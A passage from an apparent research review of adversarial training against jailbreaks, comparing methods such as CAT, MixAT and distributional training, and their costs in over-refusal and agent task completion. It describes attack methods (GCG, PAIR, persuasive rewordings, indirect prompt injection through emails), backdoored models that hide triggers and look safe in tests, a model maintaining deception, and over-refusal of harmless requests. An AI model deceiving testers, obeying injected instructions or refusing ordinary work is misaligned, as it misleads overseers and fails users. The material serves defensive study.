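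The two versions also differed in the weight of the adversarial loss, which was 0.1 with the penalty and 0.5 in ordinary CAT. The lower weight could by itself explain the better answers from Vicuna. When Fu and Wang varied $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1.0, neither robustness nor the quality of answers followed a clear trend. They suggest that the optimiser's rescaling of gradients hid the effect. The experiments therefore provide little evidence that the singular values matter in real models.

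The analysis builds on a 2025 result on attack length by Fu, Ding and colleagues. In a similar simplified setting, they proved that training with only a few perturbed examples in the prompt can produce strong robustness. They took this proof and their experiments as evidence that training on short adversarial suffixes helps language models withstand longer ones. If that holds generally, developers who want to train on real tokens could use shorter suffixes, which leave far fewer combinations to search. But the proof again concerns vectors that move by limited distances, and attacks can differ from those used in training in ways other than length.

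## Do the unwanted responses stay suppressed when the prompts change?

Adversarial training usually suppresses unwanted responses to the kinds of prompt it trained on, but they often return when a user rewords the request. Training on a wider range of prompts has greatly reduced this problem. How much of it remains depends on the test, and a leading method looked far weaker on one new test than it had on earlier ones.

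### Measuring the worst case

Researchers normally report a separate success rate for each type of attack. A user needs only one attack to work, so a more relevant measure is the worst-case success rate, the share of test requests for which at least one attack in a set obtains the unwanted response. If $A_k$ is the set of requests, out of $n$, on which attack $k$ succeeds, then

$$\max_k \frac{|A_k|}{n} \;\le\; \frac{|A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_m|}{n} \;\le\; \sum_k \frac{|A_k|}{n}.$$

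The middle quantity is the worst-case rate. It equals the left-hand side if the weaker attacks succeed only on requests where the strongest one also does, and the right-hand side if no two attacks succeed on the same request.

The experiments in *MIXAT* used seven kinds of test on 40 requests. After CAT, no single attack on Zephyr-7B succeeded on more than 42.5% of the requests, but for 70% of them, at least one attack succeeded, because different attacks worked on different requests. With R2D2, GCG, the attack used in training, never succeeded, but persuasive rewordings succeeded on 65% of requests, and for 77.5%, at least one attack succeeded.

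"Worst case" here means the worst of the attacks tried. Adding another attack can raise the rate but never lower it, so the rate is a lower limit on what a determined user could achieve.

### Perturbing paraphrases instead of the original request

CAT searches a small ball around the embeddings of the original request, which contains none of the request's rewordings. MixAT, the method that *MIXAT* introduces, first rewords the request and then searches the ball around the new wording. With $R(x)$ for the set of rewordings and $E$ for the embeddings, its permitted inputs are

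$$\big\{\, E(x') + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon \,\big\}.$$

MixAT trains a model to refuse both original and reworded requests. For example, a language model might reword "What do you get when you mix red and yellow?" as "I'm teaching an art class tomorrow and need to know what red and yellow make." MixAT perturbs the embeddings of the reworded request to make the unwanted answer more likely, then trains the target model to refuse. The rewordings draw on 40 persuasion strategies and are used in half of the training batches by default. The other half start from the original request, as in CAT.

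The table shows success rates on Zephyr-7B for three of the attacks and for all seven tests together.

| Training | GCG | Persuasive rewordings | Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 85% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 65% | 7.5% | 77.5% |
| CAT | 5% | 40% | 42.5% | 70% |
| Rewordings only | 55% | 2.5% | 15% | 77.5% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 15% |

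R2D2 and training on rewordings alone have the same worst-case rate, but each is weak against the kind of attack the other resists. MixAT does well against both kinds of attack, including PAIR, which was not used in its training.

With 40 requests, 15% is only six successes, and the sampling error is about 11 points either way. The attacks are also partly random. Three runs against the same CAT model gave worst-case rates of 70%, 40% and 55%, while three runs against MixAT gave 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%. The gap between the methods is larger than either source of error. A larger test with 240 requests, which left out GCG because of the compute it needs, gave 56.2% for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT. The same attacks had never succeeded against MixAT on the first 40 of those requests.

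Raising the share of training batches that used rewordings from zero to 10% gave most of the benefit, cutting the worst-case rate from 75% to 22.5%. Larger shares gave rates between 5% and 20%, with no clear trend. A variant that trained on rewordings and embedding perturbations in separate batches was less reliable, with rates from 15% to 72.5% depending on the mixture. Perturbing the rewordings therefore seems to work better than alternating between the two methods.

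MixAT also depends on repeating the search for adversarial examples as the model changes. When all the examples came from the original model, the worst-case rate rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B.

The subject of the request matters as well as its wording. The 40 requests came from the HarmBench test set. With 40 requests from XSTest's harmful set instead, PAIR's success rate rose from 7.5% to 87.5% against R2D2 and fell from 42.5% to zero against CAT. The ranking of the two models reversed, so a developer who tested only one set would have been misled about which model resists rewriting better.

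### A test that starts from the answer

Hu and colleagues added a test that had not been applied to any of these methods, using prompts written by a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can easily produce a response to a prompt but not a prompt for a given response. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and can fill them in at any position, so someone can fix the response, leave the prompt blank, and have the model write prompts that would plausibly come before it. For "The colour is orange", it might fill in "What colour is a ripe satsuma?"

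Such prompts don't depend on one model's weaknesses. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, prompts that worked on Llama 3 8B also worked on other models much more often than GCG's prompts did, and they were more varied. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on 100 requests. The older tests were GCG, PAIR, random changes to the request, and repeated sampling with the original wording.

| Training | Highest rate among the four older tests | Sampled prompts | Worst case |
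|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 13% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 15% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 56% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG prompts | 4% | 77% | 77% |
| Distributional training | 8% | 32% | 36% |

The last row of the table is Hu and colleagues' own method. The MixAT model is the version also trained on some GCG prompts, and its worst-case rate in the original experiments was 15%. Hu and colleagues tested the published model, so retraining can't explain the rise to 77%. They used different requests and a different judge, but the four older tests succeeded on only 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% of requests. Together those tests can have succeeded on at most 10 of the 100 requests, so at least 67 requests drew unwanted responses only under the new test.

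MixAT was still the most robust of the earlier methods, but its low worst-case rate had depended on which attacks were in the set. The same was true of CAT and LAT. The four older tests together succeeded on at most 17% of requests for CAT and 25% for LAT.

Hu and colleagues counted a request as a failure if any of about 1,000 attempts on it succeeded, so the 77% rate is the share of requests with at least one success, not the share of natural prompts that worked. A small chance of success on each attempt adds up over that many attempts, which is partly why the new test is demanding. However, the test with random alterations also made 1,000 attempts per request and never succeeded against CAT or LAT.

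### Search error and coverage error

Hu and colleagues explain these failures by separating two errors. Ideally, the average in the min-max objective would cover all the prompts that might lead to an unwanted response. They call this average the population robust risk, $R_{\text{pop}}$. In practice, developers use a fixed set of prompts, and replace the maximum with whatever the search finds. Write $R_{\text{emp}}$ for the average of the true maxima over the fixed set, and $R_{\text{found}}$ for the average of the losses found by the search. Then

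$$R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{found}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{emp}})}_{\text{coverage error}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{emp}} - R_{\text{found}})}_{\text{search error}}.$$

Suppose the search finds an average loss of 0.1, the true maxima average 0.3, and the average over all prompts people might write is 2.0. The search error is 0.2 (0.3 − 0.1) and the coverage error is 1.7 (2.0 − 0.3). A perfect search would remove only the search error, and the model would still fail on most prompts outside the training set.

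Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods mainly addressed the search error. CAT searches hard around each training prompt, but a request put into the past tense or another language can lie well outside that region. They also cite Schmidt and colleagues' proof that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning, which suggests a few hundred requests will not be enough.

Their method, distributional adversarial training, uses the diffusion model to widen the set of prompts:

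1. Take an unwanted response for each of 100 behaviours in HarmBench's training set.
2. Sample 1,000 prompts that could lead to each response.
3. Try every prompt on the model to be trained, and keep the 16 that produce the worst responses for each behaviour. This gives 1,600 prompts.
4. Run CAT's embedding search around those prompts and update the weights with the away and toward losses, plus a KL penalty on ordinary text.

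They also dropped the cut-off in the away loss because the models were more robust without it. They made the same change to the CAT model in their comparison and gave both methods the same number of weight updates.

On Llama 3 8B, the worst-case rate was 88% with CAT and 36% with the method. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, it was 93% with CAT, 75% with MixAT using GCG prompts, and 18% with distributional training.

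One ablation supports the idea that both errors matter. When Hu and colleagues trained a model on the sampled prompts without the embedding search, it resisted most of those prompts but failed on 88% of requests with random alterations. CAT had the same worst-case rate, but its failures were on the sampled prompts, and it withstood random alterations. Only the model trained with both the sampled prompts and the embedding search did well on both tests.

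A second ablation varied the number of prompts sampled per behaviour. The new test succeeded on 54% of requests with one prompt and on 22% with 16. The main comparison gives 32% for the same test, so the 22% figure is uncertain, but the downward trend is what the explanation predicts.

When Hu and colleagues kept the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour instead of the 16 most effective, the test succeeded on 61% of requests, which is worse than the result with a single effective prompt. They conclude that training needs natural prompts that are likely to produce the unwanted response. But they chose the prompts by their effect on the model being trained, and all of them came from the same diffusion model. The experiment therefore shows that effective prompts are better training examples than ineffective ones, not that they have to be natural.

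### What the theorem covers

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the coverage error that remains. If the loss never exceeds $M$ in size, and the diffusion model's prompts differ from real ones by an average total variation distance of $\varepsilon$, then

$$|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon,$$

where $R_{\text{diff}}$ is the robust risk on the diffusion model's prompts. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. With $M = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two risks differ by at most 1. A diffusion model that imitates human prompts more closely would make the bound tighter.

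However, the bound is of little use for interpreting the actual results. Hu and colleagues did not measure $\varepsilon$ for unwanted responses, and the away loss has no limit unless it is clipped. They also kept only 1.6% of the sampled prompts for training, so the training prompts did not follow the distribution in the theorem. The theorem also concerns an average over prompts, while the tests count a request as a failure if any prompt elicits the unwanted response.

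### How much of the gain comes from a familiar test?

Distributional training and the new test used the same method to sample prompts. The requests were different, so the model had not seen the test prompts, but it had trained on many in the same style. R2D2 had a similar advantage against GCG.

Almost all of the improvement appears on this one test. The four older tests together succeeded on at most 18% of requests after distributional training, at most 17% after CAT and at most 10% after MixAT. Because these are upper limits, they don't establish a ranking, but they provide no evidence that the new method is more robust to anything except sampled prompts.

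The comparison also left out past-tense requests and translations, the examples that Hu and colleagues used to introduce the problem. If their explanation is right, wider coverage should help with these too. Testing on rewordings from an unrelated source would be better evidence than testing on another sample from the diffusion model.

### Giving more weight to the hardest examples

If coverage is the main problem, making better use of the existing prompts should bring only limited gains. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues tried this approach in the work that improved CAPO. Ordinary training averages the losses $L_1, \dots, L_n$ in a batch. They replaced the average with

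$$c \,\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i/c}\Big),$$

whose gradient gives each example a weight proportional to $e^{L_i/c}$. If four examples have losses of 0, 0, 0 and 2, the last gets 71% of the weight when $c = 1$ and 29% when $c = 10$. A small $c$ concentrates training on the prompts that still work, while a very large $c$ brings back the ordinary average. In the full method, $c$ changes during training, and another term limits how far the weights can move from equality.

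When they added reweighting to MixAT on Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate fell from 12.5% to 5%, or from five requests to two. The other three attacks had already failed on every request. Their tests did not include persuasive rewordings or sampled prompts, and they acknowledge that reweighting known examples does not guarantee robustness to very different attacks. Too much reweighting also made models less robust, apparently because training concentrated on too few examples.

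### Training against an attacker that learns

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, widened the training prompts in a different way. They trained one language model to rewrite requests so that a second would answer them, then trained the second to refuse the successful rewrites. The attacker received no examples of existing attacks and learned by reinforcement learning, with the reward

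$$\text{reward} = (\text{how fully the other model complied}) \times (\text{how well the answer met the original request}).$$

Both factors lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying them keeps the attacker from earning a high reward by turning the request into a harmless one. If the other model complies fully with the harmless request (1.0) but its answer has almost nothing to do with the original request (0.1), the reward is 0.1, whereas averaging the two factors would give 0.55.

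For a given prompt, the second model, Llama 3.1 8B, usually refused every time or complied every time, so its sampled responses provided hardly any gradient for training. Reinforcement learning raised its refusal rate on the successful rewrites only from zero to 48%. Markasserithodi and colleagues then sampled many responses to each rewrite, kept the best refusals, and fine-tuned the model on them together with ordinary answers to harmless requests.

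The harm score used to measure the result ranges from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and other responses score higher the more convincing and specific they are. Across five kinds of attack that were absent from training, the average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a drop of 43.2%. Vaguer answers lower the score even if the model refuses no more often, so this drop doesn't mean that 43.2% fewer attacks succeeded.

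For comparison, they repeated the training with prompts from PAIR instead of the learned attacker's rewrites. The table shows harm scores averaged over two sets of 100 requests.

| Attack in the test | Before training | Trained on PAIR's prompts | Trained on the learned attacker's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Branching search over rewrites | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
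| Evolutionary search over prompts | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Persuasive rewordings | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Training on one kind of attack protected the model strongly against that kind but little against the rest, while training on more varied prompts protected it moderately against most of them. The experiment used no embedding perturbations, so the broader protection must have come from the prompts, which supports the coverage explanation.

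However, a user can choose the attack that works best. Persuasive rewording works best against the model trained on PAIR's prompts, with a score of 0.54, and PAIR works best against the model trained against the learned attacker, with 0.51. Training against the learned attacker gives much better results on average, but the strongest attack does about equally well against both models. On one set of requests, that training left the refusal rate for PAIR's prompts unchanged at 11%, so the improvement there came entirely from less convincing or less specific answers.

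Translation is the clearest exception to the general improvement. Training on varied English prompts weakened the model's refusals in other languages. On the same set of requests, it refused 92% of translated prompts before training and 77% afterwards, though the answers it gave were rarely detailed enough to raise the harm score much.

Training the attacker and the other model against each other for two more rounds lowered the average harm score to 0.162 and then 0.115. It also lowered the score for PAIR, the strongest attack, to about 0.25, but the score for translation hardly changed.

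Markasserithodi and colleagues also report that PAIR and GCG prompts from a public collection never succeeded against their model after the first round. Reusing old prompts is a weaker test than a direct attack, and can make a newly trained model seem much more robust than it is. In *MIXAT*'s experiments, PAIR prompts written for the original Zephyr-7B worked on only 15% of requests when reused on a CAT model, but PAIR succeeded on 55% when run directly against that model.

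### When training strengthens a hidden response

A backdoor is an extreme case of coverage error. If developers don't know the trigger, their training prompts almost certainly lack it. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the model fails on all of those, its average failure rate is 0.0001%, which no ordinary test would detect. A worst-case rate would reveal the problem only if one of the attacks found the trigger.

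Hubinger and colleagues planted such backdoors in 2024 to see whether safety training would remove them. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the unwanted behaviour survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they appeared safe in tests but still behaved badly when given the real trigger.

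The min-max objective allows a model to keep giving an unwanted response to prompts that the search didn't find. For example, a model might name the colour orange whenever the prompt gives the year as 2024, and sometimes when the prompt merely mentions a calendar. A search that doesn't know the trigger may find only the calendar prompts. Training then penalises the response to those prompts, and the model can lower its loss either by never naming the colour or by naming it only when the prompt gives the exact year. Both changes stop the response to every prompt the search found, so the training loss doesn't favour either.

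Sheshadri and colleagues followed up this result with LAT, which does not need the trigger. They ran some experiments with no information about the triggers and others with approximate triggers that other researchers had reconstructed. The approximate triggers should have reduced the coverage error, but they helped ordinary preference training on only two of the five models. On the other three, the response to the real trigger was almost as harmful as before.

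For the four backdoors with complete figures, LAT without a trigger worked better than preference training with approximate triggers. Using LAT with approximate triggers worked better still, with reward scores between 0.69 and 3.75 on all five models when the real trigger was present. Perturbing activations can apparently elicit a response that prompts with approximate triggers do not.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem Hubinger and colleagues raised, but this claim is stronger than their experiments support. They tested different models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, whose backdoors responded to fixed keywords, and the method relied on knowing roughly what the unwanted response was.

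### Conditions closer to real use

The controlled comparisons all used open models, because training a model requires access to its weights. Paraphrases still helped in larger models. On Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in *MIXAT*, the worst-case rate was 82.5% with CAT and 7.5% with MixAT.

How precisely a model's weights are stored can also affect the result. The main Zephyr-7B figures are for models that stored each weight in 4 bits during both training and testing to save memory. Without this compression, MixAT's worst-case rate was 22.5% instead of 15%, and a retrained CAT model's was 90% instead of 67.5%. Some of the difference may be chance, given how much CAT's results varied between runs, but developers should test the same version of the model that people will use.

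Users can also repeat a prompt and may get a different response. In *MIXAT*'s experiments, which sampled ten responses to each prompt from Llama 3 8B, making the sampling more random barely changed the average attack success rate but increased the chance that at least one of the ten responses was unwanted. Testing only one response per prompt would have missed this increase.

Evidence from commercial models is harder to connect to a training method. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* cites tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI systems, on an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. After acting deceptively, the model sometimes maintained the deception when the testers asked follow-up questions. Apollo tested whether the deception persisted within a conversation and did not compare the model before and after adversarial training. Commercial services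 may also filter prompts and responses outside the model, so a failed attack on the service does not show that the model itself has stopped producing the unwanted response.

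## What else does the model lose?

Adversarial training usually leaves a language model's scores on knowledge tests almost unchanged, but it makes the model refuse many harmless requests. The model also often completes fewer tasks when it works as an agent with tools such as email and databases. Each loss needs its own test, because a model can score well on knowledge tests and still refuse harmless requests, or start a task and not finish it.

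### Knowledge and willingness to answer

MMLU and ARC are two common tests of knowledge. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects, and ARC has school science questions. XSTest measures willingness to answer, using 250 harmless requests that look unsafe, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Xhonneux and colleagues added a set of 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, like the harmful requests in HarmBench. The table gives the percentage scores that *MIXAT* reports for Zephyr-7B.

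| Training | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | Harmless commands answered | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 56.2 | 55.2 | 100 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 56.1 | 52.9 | 30.0 | 33.6 |
| CAT | 54.8 | 51.1 | 97.5 | 50.8 |
| Rewordings only | 56.4 | 54.2 | 97.5 | 94.0 |
| MixAT | 55.8 | 54.0 | 97.5 | 74.0 |
| LAT with a KL penalty | 55.4 | 34.5 | 95.0 | 93.2 |
| LAT with a utility loss | 22.9 | 23.2 | 45.0 | 38.4 |

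R2D2 lost a tenth of a point on MMLU but answered only a third of the harmless XSTest requests, and it also did badly on the harmless commands. CAT's model answered nearly all the commands but only half of the XSTest requests, so alarming words seem to have triggered its refusals more than the form of the request did.

Zephyr-7B appears to lose much less with MixAT than with CAT, but its XSTest score with MixAT is uncertain. Two further training runs with different random seeds scored 62.8 and 88.4, although the average score on the multiple-choice tests differed by only 0.6 points across the three runs. MixAT also did worse on two other models. The share of XSTest requests answered fell from 98.0% to 40.0% on Llama 3 8B and from 98.8% to 47.2% on Qwen2.5-32B, while MMLU scores fell by only 1.7 and 0.4 points.

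LAT with a utility loss is the clearest exception to the rule that models keep their knowledge. Its scores of about 23% are no better than guessing, since most questions in these tests have four options. However, the training may have damaged the model's ability to handle the multiple-choice format rather than made it forget the answers. On MT-Bench, where a language model judges the quality of a conversation, it scored 54.4 out of 100, about the same as MixAT's 54.3. A model that had lost most of its knowledge would probably have done worse.

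The LAT results also depend heavily on the settings. *MIXAT* reports that a LAT version of Zephyr-7B, trained for the paper because none was public, was hard to make robust without making it much less useful. The paper also reports a failed attempt to reproduce the published LAT version of Llama 3 8B with the released code. The published model scored 73.1% on ARC's easier questions, compared with 79.1% before LAT, while the reproduction scored 57.9%.

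### Worse answers without more robustness

Even when an adversarially trained model answers, the answer may be worse than before. MixAT lowered the MT-Bench score more for models that started with higher scores, from 61.4 to 54.3 on Zephyr-7B, from 73.3 to 55.6 on Llama 3 8B and from 85.3 to 62.3 on Qwen2.5-14B.

Much of this loss doesn't seem to come from gains in robustness. Training Qwen2.5-32B on rewordings alone lowered its MT-Bench score from 85.4 to 71.6, yet at least one attack still succeeded on every test request. The model also answered 92% of XSTest, so widespread refusal can't explain the drop. A more likely cause is the utility loss term, which trains the model on UltraChat conversations. These may have improved a weak model, but a strong one may have learned to imitate answers worse than its own.

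A KL penalty instead keeps the model close to its own earlier answers, and the scores fit this explanation. LAT with a KL penalty scored 82.6 on Qwen2.5-14B, close to the original 85.3. But that model was also much less robust than MixAT's, so the penalty may not be the only reason its score stayed high. Comparing the two terms with the same search and robustness would settle the question.

### Two incompatible XSTest scores

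Hu and colleagues found the same general pattern with distributional training, which widens the set of training prompts. They report scores as fractions of 1.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, MMLU | Llama 3 8B, XSTest | Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-14B, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 0.638 | 0.660 | 0.789 | 0.748 |
| CAT | 0.637 | 0.464 | 0.787 | 0.544 |
| MixAT with GCG prompts | 0.612 | 0.456 | 0.778 | 0.388 |
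| Distributional training | 0.639 | 0.464 | 0.773 | 0.464 |

On Llama 3 8B, distributional training was much more robust than CAT in the worst case and had the same XSTest score. On Qwen2.5-14B, the model trained this way refused more than the one trained with CAT. It also lost some knowledge, as its score fell from 0.862 to 0.816 on ARC's easier questions and from 0.619 to 0.584 on the harder ones.

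Llama 3 8B scored 0.672 on XSTest after circuit-breaker training, slightly higher than before. Hu and colleagues disregard this result because the training data included XSTest. The score shows that a model can learn to answer those particular requests, but not that it would answer other harmless requests that look unsafe.

These XSTest scores can't be compared with those in *MIXAT*, even after multiplying by 100. Both papers tested the untrained Llama 3 8B and the same two published, adversarially trained versions of it:

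| Llama 3 8B | *MIXAT*'s XSTest score | Hu and colleagues' XSTest score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 98.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| LAT | 63.6 | 44.4 | 19.2 |
| MixAT with GCG prompts | 47.6 | 45.6 | 2.0 |

The differences between the two scales range from 2 to 32 points, so no fixed correction can convert one set of scores into the other. The choice of scale also changes which method looks better. MixAT with GCG prompts lowered the score by 50.4 points on one scale and 20.4 on the other, and LAT did much better than it on one scale but slightly worse on the other.

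The scoring rules probably differ. *MIXAT* checked only whether the model refused, while Hu and colleagues say only that they followed the standard protocol. A rule that also penalised partial or evasive answers would give lower scores. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found that Llama 3 8B refused 4.22% of XSTest's harmless requests. It therefore answered about 96%, which is much closer to *MIXAT*'s figure for the untrained model than to Hu and colleagues' figure.

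### How a benchmark can hide the loss

A chat model receives each message inside a chat template, a fixed pattern of text that marks where the user's message begins and ends. Safety tests normally include the template, but the standard versions of MMLU and ARC leave it out. Xhonneux and colleagues identified this as a flaw in earlier evaluations, because users can't turn the template off for harmless questions. A model may refuse most requests inside the template and still behave normally without it. It would then look robust in the safety tests and useful on MMLU and ARC, even though it would refuse most of what users ask.

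Including the template greatly widened the gap between R2D2 and Zephyr-7B, the same model without adversarial training. On MMLU, the gap grew from 0.1 points to 7.8, and *MIXAT* reports scores with the template of 47.8 for R2D2 and 55.6 for Zephyr-7B. On ARC-Challenge, it grew from 2.3 points to 8.8. The template doesn't penalise every adversarially trained model, since MixAT's model scored 55.9 on MMLU with it, slightly above Zephyr-7B.

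Some benchmarks would hide refusals even with the template. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that ARC only compares the probabilities of the possible answers. Suppose a model is almost certain to refuse a question and gives its four possible answers these probabilities:

| Response | Probability |
|---|---|
| A refusal | 0.970 |
| Answer A (correct) | 0.015 |
| Answer B | 0.006 |
| Answer C | 0.005 |
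| Answer D | 0.004 |

The benchmark marks this question as correct because A is the most probable of the four answers, but a user who asked it would get a refusal 97% of the time.

The wording of test questions can hide the loss as well. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused harmful requests phrased as commands but answered them when they were polite. The harmful requests used in training were mostly commands, so the model had apparently learned to refuse commands. MT-Bench does use the chat template, but a model can do badly on it even if few of its requests are commands, and R2D2 still scored 50.2.

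This failure makes the model both less useful and less safe. It also means that developers can't infer from refusals alone that the model has learned what they intended. A better test would put harmless and harmful requests in the same grammatical forms, so that the model has to tell them apart by content.

### Agents that stop working

Refusing is a poor solution for an agent. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's emails, and one of them contains a hidden instruction to forward a private file. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that reaches the model through the material it reads for a task. An agent that stops when it sees the instruction protects the file but doesn't write the summary. It needs to ignore the instruction and still summarise the emails.

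He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, measured how adversarial training affects ordinary tasks of this kind. They collected successful injections with two automated attack methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, and used each collection to train two small open models. They compared two kinds of training:

- Supervised training records the agent's actions on a task with clean data, then teaches it to take the same actions when the data contains an injection.
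- Reinforcement learning lets the agent act for itself, and gives a reward of 1 if it completes the user's task without carrying out the injected one, and 0 otherwise.

Both also included clean tasks to preserve usefulness. The table shows the share of 97 harmless tasks that each agent completed with no injection present. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark not used in training.

| Model and source of training attacks | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training |
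|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 61.9% | 54.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 61.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RL-Hammer | 40.2% | 29.9% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 40.2% | 25.8% | 16.5% |

Qwen3-4B completed one fewer task after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, a drop of about one percentage point. Llama 3.1 8B went from 39 completed tasks to 15 or 16 after supervised training, a drop far too large to be chance.

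Reinforcement learning preserved more usefulness in all four conditions, but it left the agents easier to attack. He and colleagues tested each agent with three kinds of injection absent from its training. The strongest injection succeeded 12.5% to 20% of the time after supervised training and 25% to 47.5% of the time after reinforcement learning, with the highest rate in the agent that lost only one task. These rates come from 40 pairs of tasks and injections, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the rate was higher after reinforcement learning each time.

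He and colleagues suggest that supervised training may lead an agent to refuse or stop whenever its data contains a command. An ordinary email saying "Please send me the figures by Friday" could then interrupt a harmless task. This would be much the same mistake as R2D2's, except that the command would be in the data instead of the user's message. Supervised training only shows the agent a correct sequence of actions, so the agent gets no feedback on what it does after it departs from that sequence.

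Reinforcement learning does give feedback on the agent's own actions, but the feedback is crude. An agent that ignores an injection but stops too early gets a reward of 0, and so does an agent that obeys the injection. The two mistakes need opposite corrections, and the reward doesn't show which action was wrong.

He and colleagues' method, also called PIPETTE, adds feedback on individual tokens. It also rewards the attacker for finding new ways to redirect the agent, since rewording one successful attack thousands of times may teach the agent little. They report that all four models they tested completed harmless tasks about as often as they did before the training. They tested three of the models on AgentDojo with attacks that adapt to the agent, and between 0% and 10% of those attacks succeeded. If other researchers can reproduce these results, most of the losses in the table came from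 the training methods and not from robustness itself.

### Is the cost unavoidable?

Making a given method stronger usually makes the model less useful. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with CAPO, varying the size of the perturbations and the strength of the preference loss. The versions ranged from a very robust model with no usefulness left on MMLU to one that was slightly more useful than the original but even less robust.

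A developer can also adjust the balance after training. The MixAT and CAT models store what they learned as a separate addition to the original weights, so the new weights are

$$W = W_0 + \lambda \,\Delta W,$$

where $W_0$ is the original, $\Delta W$ is the learned addition and $\lambda$ sets how much of it to apply. The experiments in *MIXAT* varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.5 on Zephyr-7B. Attacks succeeded less often as $\lambda$ rose, but above 1 the models began to refuse many more harmless requests. For MixAT, values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness at little cost.

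Each of these curves shows what one method can achieve, and a better method can shift the whole curve. Hu and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty and the number of search steps for several methods on Llama 3 8B, then plotted robustness against XSTest scores. Distributional training was more robust than CAT and MixAT at every level of willingness to answer. Even when it answered nearly as many harmless requests as the original model, it was as robust as the earlier methods. However, Hu and colleagues measured robustness only with prompts from the diffusion model, which gives distributional training an advantage.

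The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas at first appears to be stronger evidence against a necessary trade-off. They gave 21 open models prompts from four benchmarks and measured over-refusal (the share of harmless prompts a model refused) and harmful compliance (the share of toxic prompts it answered unsafely). If refusing more were the only way to be safer, models with more over-refusal should have had less harmful compliance. The correlation between the two rates was −0.03, almost zero.

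| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

These rates are from OR-Bench, a set of borderline requests. Qwen2.5-7B did well on both measures, while Airavata-7B, a model from India, did badly on both. A high refusal rate is therefore not good evidence that a model is safe. Some refusals had little to do with danger. For example, Llama 3 8B refused to help plan a website for debating free speech.

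But a correlation across models can't determine whether each developer faces a trade-off. The models differ in their training data, their general ability and the skill of their developers, and these differences can hide the trade-off. Suppose two developers each make a lenient and a strict model:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A, lenient | 5% | 15% |
| Developer A, strict | 15% | 5% |
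| Developer B, lenient | 15% | 25% |
| Developer B, strict | 25% | 15% |

Each developer has to accept ten points more over-refusal to get ten points less harmful compliance, but the correlation across the four models is zero because developer A does better on both measures. The audit is consistent with both a hidden trade-off like this one and no trade-off. To tell which is true, researchers need to change one model's training and keep everything else the same, as in the experiments on Gemma and Llama.

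The sample of 21 models is also small. Even if the models were independent, a correlation of −0.03 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.46 to 0.40. Several of the models belong to the same families, and Al Hasan and Biswas found that models in a family behave alike, so the real uncertainty is greater. They also found that judges agreed well about over-refusal but much less about harmful compliance, and errors in either measure tend to push a correlation towards zero.

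The audit also used toxic prompts from existing benchmarks, which are much easier to withstand than prompts found by searching against each model. *MIXAT* reports that untrained Qwen2.5-14B gave unwanted responses to only 15% of plain harmful requests, but for every request, at least one attack succeeded. So although Qwen2.5-7B avoided most unsafe answers in the audit with very little over-refusal, the audit doesn't show whether it could withstand determined attacks with as little.

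Comparisons between versions of one model give better evidence that robustness can come with less over-refusal. Three MixAT training runs on Zephyr-7B all had a worst-case success rate of 12.5%, but their XSTest scores ranged from 62.8 to 88.4. The runs differed only in the random seed, so at least 25 points of over-refusal were unnecessary for that level of measured robustness. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of sampled prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, attacks from the diffusion model succeeded much less often, while the XSTest score stayed near 0.4.

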